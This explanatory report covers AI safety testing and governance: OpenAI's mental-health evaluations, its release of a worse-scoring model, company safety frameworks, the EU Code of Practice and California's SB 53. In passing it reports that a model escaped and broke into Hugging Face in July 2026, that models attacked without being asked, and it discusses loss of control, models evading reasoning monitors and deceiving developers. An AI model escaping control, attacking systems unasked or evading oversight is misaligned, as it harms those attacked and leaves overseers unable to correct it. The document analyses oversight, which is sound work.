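OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) announced that the company's standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also estimated how many users were affected and reported how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the model's replies.

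| Subject | Users with possible signs in a given week | Automated test score, August model to October model | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change considerably, because rare conditions are hard to count. For example, if 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The estimate would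 then be more than twice the true number.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model retested only on cases it failed will usually score better even if it hasn't improved, because some of the failures were due to chance. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, even though they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August model. Their judgement is the better evidence that the update helped, and they found that the October model still gave 48 to 61 per cent as many undesired replies as GPT-4o on these difficult conversations.

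### From a question about dependence to a score

"Unhealthy dependence" is too vague to test for, so OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide to what counts. The guide separates healthy use from warning signs, such as attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the wider mental health work by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models and advising on the approach.

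The testers then collect difficult conversations and have the new model reply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI rather than to people. OpenAI wants a warm reply that tells the user the chatbot is there to add to the good things people give, not replace them. A second language model checks each reply against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share of replies that don't break it.

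By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users, who respond to what the model writes, and grading every reply in a long conversation instead of just the last. This is closer to real use, because a model can slowly give way over many messages. But a score per reply can make a conversation look safer than it is. If each reply has a 96 per cent chance of passing and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation pass is only about 44 per cent. That chance is much higher if failures cluster in a few conversations.

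The test grades only what the model writes, so even a perfect score would leave out much of what people mean by dependence, which develops in a person's life over weeks or months. A lonely user might enjoy talking to a chatbot so much that they never call a friend, even if the chatbot regularly tells them to. To measure that, researchers would have to follow real people for longer than most developers wait between releases.

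The graders also need a correct answer to compare each reply with, and experts don't always agree on one. In OpenAI's reviews, clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A score of 97 per cent therefore means that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's written policy, but an individual clinician might have judged many of those replies differently.

People in distress may not say so openly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, including 300 role plays about suicide designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. In Mpathic's test on eating disorders, users presented some signs of a disorder as dieting, discipline or fitness, which a model could easily mistake for ordinary requests for advice.

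### What happens after a poor result

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 show more testing, but also how free the company still is to release a model with a worse score. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the final reply with one from the new model, and used software to label the results. The company predicted that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. This method reflects ordinary use better than a set of deliberately hard cases does. But because the new model writes only the last reply, the method can't show how a conversation would have developed if that model had been replying from the start.

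On 6 August, OpenAI released an updated version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares it, in conversations with simulated users, with the model ChatGPT had been using.

| Subject | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The drop in the self-harm score was statistically significant. The share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, although a version from May had done worse. OpenAI still released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

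This resembles the decision of April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted a trial with users over a warning from its testers. The later trial provides much better evidence because it checked for harmful replies, whereas the earlier one measured whether people liked the model. But a trial has to be very large to settle the matter. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent still held, a week-long trial with 100,000 people would include only about 150 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The system card doesn't give the size of the trial.

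OpenAI has said that it will block launches over such problems, so a poor result can delay a release. But it hasn't published a minimum score for self-harm or emotional reliance that a model must reach before release. In its September system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses the term "blocking" for the alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and reports emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of those tests, so OpenAI didn't face the same choice again.

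Anthropic also keeps these results apart from its tests for catastrophic risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has one group of tests for the Responsible Scaling Policy and another for "safeguards and harmlessness", which includes user wellbeing. Opus 5.5's mental health results were comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the public can use in a more restricted form called Fable 5.1, describes the results of the second group as mixed compared with the previous model, and Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1.

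### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders have found both progress and serious gaps. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, mentions two independent studies in which newer OpenAI models did better than older ones. In one, the research organisation Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

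The same month, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" to children. OpenAI had launched this version in August. Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, reports results for 201 prompts that clinical experts thought called for crisis resources. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33 per cent of its replies before the launch and 23 per cent afterwards. The share with any medical resource fell from 77 to 74 per cent. With so few prompts, the fall in medical resources could easily be chance, but the fall in hotline mentions probably isn't.

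In August, OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.987 for self-harm in its tests for under-18s. Both results could be right, because OpenAI counted replies that didn't break its rules, while the institute looked for replies that pointed the user to help. A kind, harmless reply with no hotline number might pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's. The institute also tested the finished product, including its alerts to parents, which often arrived late or not at all. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*, the institute discloses that it receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, among others, so its harsh verdict doesn't favour a funder.

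### Two lists with different rules

Developers therefore work with two lists, a short one of risk domains and a longer one of ordinary safety tests on subjects such as self-harm, extremism and sexual content. OpenAI's August system card shows how differently the company treats the two lists.

| | Risk domains | Ordinary safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could the model do at its best? | How does the model behave in use? |
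| Setting | Maximum reasoning effort | Lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use |
| Standard | Published capability thresholds | Mostly the previous model's score |
| After a bad result | The framework requires particular safeguards | The company decides whether the model is good enough |

There are good reasons to keep the lists separate. A developer can learn about flattery and emotional reliance from ordinary use and correct a mistake, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025, but it has to write a biology test before anyone engineers a pandemic. A more capable model is also usually more dangerous in biology but may be better at noticing that a user is in trouble, so a capability threshold would make little sense for emotional reliance. And if 20 ordinary tests could each trigger the same response as a biological threshold, the few people who decide on releases would have less time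 for the worst risks.

The main objection is that small harms to very many people can add up. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, that is also sudden or impossible to remedy. By October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15 per cent of them still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people. If poor replies caused one extra death a year for every 500 of those people, a rate made up for illustration, 2,700 would die each year, but not in a single catastrophe. Nobody knows the real rate, and good replies may prevent more deaths than poor ones cause.

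The reported cases are reason enough to take the possibility seriously. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, and people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. These links don't establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and some cases also involved other companies' models. But developers have thresholds and required safeguards for biology, even though they have had no comparable record of deaths to learn from there.

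This supports stricter rules for the second list more than it supports merging the two lists. A developer could publish a minimum score for each ordinary test, then either delay any model that falls short or publicly explain the exception. The Youth AI Safety Institute already uses such a rule, requiring a model to detect 95 per cent of crises. ChatGPT failed it in three of five categories, including suicide and self-harm. OpenAI would have to choose its own figure, because it makes its tests deliberately hard and changes them often. A fixed minimum would also tempt it to make the tests easier. Even so, with a minimum of 0.95 for self-harm, the company could not have released the August model without fixing the problem or openly breaking its own rule.

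## Who can change a company's list

A developer whose model misses a published minimum can fix the model, admit that it is breaking its own rule, or change the rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote their own safety framework and can rewrite it. Their procedures differ in who has to approve a change and how much the public finds out about it.

Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and its developer would rather not restrict it. The developer could remove cyber from its list of domains, raise the cyber threshold above what the model can do, or leave the framework alone and decide that the test results don't show the model has reached the threshold. The model would be equally dangerous in each case, but some of these moves would be easier for outsiders to spot. Anyone who compares two versions of a framework can see that a domain is missing. A higher threshold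 is harder to notice because the change may be only a few words long. To dispute a judgement about one model, outsiders need the test results, and the developer decides how many of those to publish.

Developers therefore hold three separate powers: naming a domain, setting its threshold, and judging whether a model has reached it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of domains in April 2025. Anthropic changed a threshold in July 2026 by narrowing its definition of doubled progress. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. Judgements can be quick. OpenAI had a few days of new test results and reached its conclusion about Astra the night before it told the public, whereas the second version of its framework came 16 months after the first.

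### Changing a domain or a threshold

All three companies write their domains and thresholds into the framework itself, so the same procedure covers a change to either.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Not specified | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
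| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The board | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |
| Who else has a say | Outside experts, industry bodies and the US government, where OpenAI thinks it appropriate | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults | Nobody named; Google draws on research, test results and industry forums |
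| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Reason for an early review | Significant new information | Not specified | Reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or Google's adherence to it, has become materially inadequate |
| What the company must publish | Version 2 has a change log, but the rules on updates don't require one | The new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences | Version 3.1 has a change log, but the rules on updates don't require one |

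OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited independence from the company's leadership. Final decisions belong to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say on the group's own decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The group does approve the threat models behind each threshold. In unclear cases, it also decides whether the framework covers a model, and models outside the framework don't have to go through the tests. The board is a stronger check on leadership because it can overturn leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

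Anthropic's board decides on every change to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose changes together. The board must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent.

Of the three companies, Google reveals the least about who decides. It promises only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review a new version, not that they must approve it. These bodies could be the board of its parent company or a committee of managers. But Google is the only one of the three to specify what a review of the framework must cover. It has to assess whether the framework is still suitable for managing the risks and whether the company has followed it.

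Review deadlines seem to have little to do with how often the companies make changes. Anthropic has no deadline, yet it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and revised it four more times by 8 July. Google has published a new version about every seven to nine months. OpenAI promises at least one review a year but was apparently still using its April 2025 text at the end of November 2026. It may have reviewed the document and left it unchanged, since it promises only to "review and potentially update" it.

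In version 2, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But version 2 was still in force when it gave Astra that rating in September 2026, two weeks after announcing a rewrite. Constantin attributes the rewrite to Astra's test results and the break-in at Hugging Face, so it seems to have been prompted more by these events than by a schedule.

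A company's control over its own list also doesn't extend to lists imposed by law, which OpenAI (2026) deals with in a separate document.

### Judging that a model has reached a threshold

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes this judgement, but leadership makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. At Google, an unnamed "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

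At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The same two people propose the thresholds and approve the findings on whether a model has reached one. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. A lenient reading of a threshold could have the same effect as weakening it, but only a change to the text would need the board's approval.

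Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests that were specified in advance and approved by its board. Anthropic replaced this with a general duty to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. These reasons are sensible, given how quickly cyber tests become outdated, but the change left more of the judgement to management.

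### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It was reportedly disbanded weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

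An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

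Both sides agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cyber. Scandinaro's move is also not in serious doubt. Adnkronos reports in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that he had joined from Anthropic in February and would now work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a complete overview. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, since all the research leaders report to her.

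Other departures made the report more alarming. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke among those who had recently left. According to Adnkronos, OpenAI had also dissolved three earlier teams concerned with long-term risk: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. This history makes the Financial Times report easier to believe, but it isn't evidence about what happened in July.

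Even if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have broken its framework. Version 2 makes leadership responsible for providing the resources to carry it out, but doesn't require a preparedness team. A reorganisation doesn't require a new version, so it wouldn't appear in a change log.

Before the Safety Advisory Group can consider a new domain, somebody has to notice the risk, collect evidence and make a case, so the way a company assigns staff to risks can affect which ones end up on the list. OpenAI's statement names three research leaders, one for each of its three Tracked Categories. It names nobody for the Research Categories or for risks outside both groups, but it was a short reply to journalists, not a full staff list.

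Before the July break-in, for example, a cyber specialist might have left it to somebody else to consider whether models would attack without being asked. A person responsible for all the domains would have had more reason to consider it. Specialists, though, are better placed to see a new danger within their own subject, and a central team can be too far from the research to see it early. OpenAI could have both specialists and a central team, but the public accounts don't establish whether it does.

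### The conflict of interest

Critics of self-regulation object that a company with a product to sell shouldn't choose its own tests. Adding a domain costs money and can delay a release, while leaving one out does the company little harm unless something goes wrong, and even then other people may suffer most of the harm.

ETV Bharat cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026. Much of that growth came after the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier. If new models bring in money this fast, delaying a release by a month to develop tests for a new domain is expensive, and the company that would lose the revenue also decides whether to delay. This doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any domain for profit. Its reasons for separating nuclear weapons, for instance, are convincing without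 a profit motive. But outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial interests influenced a company's decision to change its list.

Competition adds to the pressure, and all three companies reserve some right to take it into account.

| Company | How a competitor's conduct can count | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that domain | It must rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
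| Google | If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google may treat the extra risk of misuse from its own model as low | Google must still judge the remaining risk acceptable, but has no specific duty to announce that it relied on the comparison |
| Anthropic | If the risk from AI across the industry is high, Anthropic may argue that its own models add relatively little to it | If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain the comparison |

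A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, restricting another model mostly inconveniences honest users. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. It wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

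But the clauses could also let the weakest developer set the level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 51 and still meet its condition of staying more protective. A third company with the same rule could then weaken its safeguards too. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this. However, the requirement becomes easier to meet as the number of poorly protected models grows, because each company's own contribution to the risk then looks smaller.

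Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of them with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections, when the pressure to compromise on safety would probably be greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

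The clauses apply to safeguards and decisions to proceed, so a competitor's behaviour doesn't directly justify dropping a domain. OpenAI's criteria make this fairly clear, because OpenAI judges whether a risk is net new by comparison with the tools of 2021, whatever other companies have released since.

### How well the replies hold up

Developers' best argument for choosing their own tests is that they know their models better than anyone else, but this mainly supports letting them measure their models and judge the results. They can test unfinished versions, remove refusals and see how a model behaves in daily use. An outside body would have had difficulty judging Astra as quickly as OpenAI did in August. Naming a domain also requires deciding which harms society should guard against, and knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority on that. Developers can also misjudge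 capabilities, as OpenAI did when it badly underestimated the model that escaped in July.

Change logs are supposed to hold companies accountable by showing what they remove from their lists, and OpenAI's log recorded the removal of persuasion. Anthropic's log omits that the company removed its policy's entry for cyber operations and dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the weapons thresholds. For the February rewrite, it only refers readers to a separate summary. Google's log omits the addition of manipulation in version 3.0.

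Readers can still find these changes by comparing versions, but only after they take effect. None of the three companies promises to publish a draft or invite public comment first. A log also doesn't show how strictly a company applies the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

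### What outside reviewers may question

Outside reviewers could address both problems if they can examine the list as well as the test results. Anthropic has the most detailed rules for this. It shares a Risk Report with reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Several reviewers may divide the report, as long as at least one sees each part. Anthropic calls this an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

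Reviewers have to consider whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Nobody specifically asks them whether a domain is missing, but they could raise it, because each report must explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess. They may publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information, though Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

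Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. If Anthropic dropped a domain, the reviewer could check that the board had approved the change and consulted the Trust, but wouldn't assess whether the decision was wise.

OpenAI gives outsiders a narrower role in version 2. They may test capabilities in the Tracked Categories and try to defeat the safeguards, but only if OpenAI decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group can ask independent experts for their opinion, but doesn't have to. Outsiders hired to test for biological risk would have no particular reason to ask why the list leaves out another risk, such as persuasion.

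Much of the outside work, such as Irregular's hacking tests and METR's report on the July break-in, has concerned particular models and incidents. Even Apollo Research's broader assignment at OpenAI is about whether models might secretly work against the company's intentions, not which other risks OpenAI should test for.

The people who have directly challenged the lists and thresholds, such as the GovAI reviewer of Google's framework and the LessWrong critics of OpenAI's, worked from published documents. They could ask any question but couldn't see the internal evidence behind the companies' choices. Anthropic's Trust could combine outside criticism with access to that kind of evidence by using its right to request an outside review of any section of a Risk Report, including the one on how Anthropic chose its risks. Such a review may be private, though, so the public might never learn what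 the reviewer thought was missing.

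## Lists set by governments

OpenAI could remove persuasion from its own framework by publishing a new version, but it can't change a list set by a government. In 2025, the European Union and California each set out which catastrophic risks developers have to manage. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models, and each government decides what its institute looks for.

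### The European Union's four risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most powerful capabilities. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers one way to meet these duties. The part of the Code on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every developer that signs it to assess four risks.

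| Risk | What the Code means by it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

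For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also defines measurable tiers, much like capability thresholds. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the developer has to describe a more worrying result in advance. Qualified outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the developer looks for them and finds none, or can show that the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

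Company lists tend to mix harms, abilities and conduct, while the Code lists them separately. Its four headings describe what could go wrong, and an appendix lists possible causes: 14 capabilities (such as long-term planning), 10 tendencies (such as seeking power or colluding with other AI systems), and various circumstances (such as how many people use the model). Persuasion is one of the capabilities, so a developer can record it as a cause of manipulation, and also of loss of control if a model might persuade its overseers not to stop it.

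The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Over nine months, they produced several versions and took comments from developers, civil society groups and other specialists. The feedback form for the first draft, COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), had a separate section on the taxonomy of systemic risks, so participants could object to the list. None of the three companies promises the public a similar chance to comment on a draft of its framework.

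Signing is voluntary. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

### How a fifth risk can get onto the list

Besides the four risks, a developer must search for others, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include the concentration of power and risks to mental health, the environment and democratic processes. The developer must also consider incidents, near misses, and warnings from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or its scientific panel.

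The developer then decides which of these risks are systemic. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have three essential features: it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products and companies that use the model. Speed and irreversibility are only contributing features, so persuasion can qualify even if most of its effects are slow and fade with time. OpenAI's 2025 criteria, by contrast, require a tracked risk to be either instantaneous or irremediable.

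Emotional reliance on chatbots would be a harder case. It clearly concerns mental health, and the potential harm grows with the number of users. But a fairly weak model can flatter a lonely person, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and leave it out. The Code has a partial remedy. If a developer learns that its model's involvement led to serious harm to someone's mental health, it must report the incident within 15 days and consider such incidents the next time it looks for systemic risks.

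This search can add a risk to one developer's list without any change to the Code. If tiers don't suit the new risk, the developer may use a looser test of acceptability, which the Code doesn't allow for the original four. Making a fifth risk compulsory for every developer would require amending the Code. In a statement on the day the Code was published, the chairs of its drafting group called on the Commission to present a procedure for such amendments. They suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases.

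The chairs also worried about which developers the rules would cover. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. Developers of much less advanced models could then face heavy testing based on a list of risks meant for the most advanced ones.

### What the Commission can enforce

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can require developers to supply documents and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also demand measures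 to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests came weeks after several AI companies disclosed security incidents, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A request doesn't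 mean that the Commission has found a violation.

The Commission needs its own expertise to judge a developer's tests. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The security of these environments matters a good deal after the break-in at Hugging Face, because a regulator that tests a model with its refusals removed takes on the same danger as the developer.

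### Manipulation returns at OpenAI

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the EU Code and California's law. The framework uses the Code's four headings, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework 13 months earlier because the risk didn't meet its criteria. It still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its approach to the most serious risks, so it now has two lists of risks.

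The new document defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. Election interference can therefore count even if nobody dies, which was doubtful under the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI attaches few duties to this category.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | EU Code (July 2025) |
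|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for manipulation | None | Yes | Yes, for every signatory |
| Tests before release | None required | None specified; OpenAI is at an early stage of developing an approach | State-of-the-art evaluations |
| Thresholds | None | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | Measurable tiers |
| Estimate of probability and severity | None required | Only for the other three risks | Required |
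| Main protection | Rules for model behaviour, limits on political use, investigations of misuse | Measures such as monitoring after release | Whatever is needed to make the risk acceptable |

OpenAI's practice has therefore changed less than its list. The company argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, because no single conversation would reveal it. But it's a weaker argument against testing whether a model can change people's minds, which Google DeepMind had already tested.

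The published manipulation entry falls short of the Code, which doesn't let a signatory replace tiers with other criteria for any of the four risks. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is in breach, because the Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted version under the Code, and that version may contain more. If it doesn't, the AI Office will have to decide whether an exploratory approach is good enough.

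The headings on weapons and loss of control show the same difference between naming a risk and testing for it. Although OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as the Code requires, its top two tiers for weapons mention only biological and chemical threats. Loss of control has three tiers, but the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for it. A model reaches the second tier if it can do the work of an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI says these tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

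The new document makes changes easier to trace. OpenAI must publish material changes within 30 days, with its reasons. It must also present the changes to a committee of its board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the Code. However, OpenAI's legal department decides which changes are needed and oversees them, so legal requirements are likely to strongly influence what the document contains.

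Other companies may have responded to the Code too. Google added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code came out. Google also promises to check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, which closely matches the review that the Code requires. In August 2025, another developer published a *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) built around the same four risks and a search for others.

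### California defines a catastrophe by its size

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, uses numbers to define a catastrophic risk. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

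- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California Assembly analyses put the limit at more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill and at 50 after amendments.

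A limit on the size of harm defines which outcomes matter but not which tests to run. Evaluations don't produce death counts, so developers have to work out which abilities could lead to 51 casualties, and California's SB 53 leaves them to set the thresholds. A domain such as "cyber" shows testers where to look but not how serious the harm must be, since it covers everything from a defaced website to a failed power grid. SB 53 combines the two approaches by listing the routes to harm as well as its size.

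California's size threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet California's definition but be far too small for OpenAI's. OpenAI uses the lower figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, though it counts deaths there without mentioning serious injuries.

Because the law requires a "single incident", it leaves out small-scale harms spread across very many users, as OpenAI's framework does. For example, 2,000 separate deaths linked to a chatbot's bad advice wouldn't count, while one accident that killed 51 people could.

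The list of routes leaves gaps as well. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack hundreds of hospitals and 60 patients die. The attack fits California's definition if the gang gives the model a goal and lets it do the rest, but probably not if gang members direct every step, because a person is then supervising the model. The EU Code would cover both versions, since its cyber heading includes making large attacks easier for malicious people. A model that started a bank run by persuading savers to withdraw their money might also fall outside California's definition, however large the losses, unless it acted without supervision and committed a crime such as theft by false pretence.

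SB 53 excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from something other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer. SB 53 is stricter here than OpenAI and Google, which both leave themselves some room for that argument when they choose safeguards.

The law also names four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state within 15 days:

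- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, without permission, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

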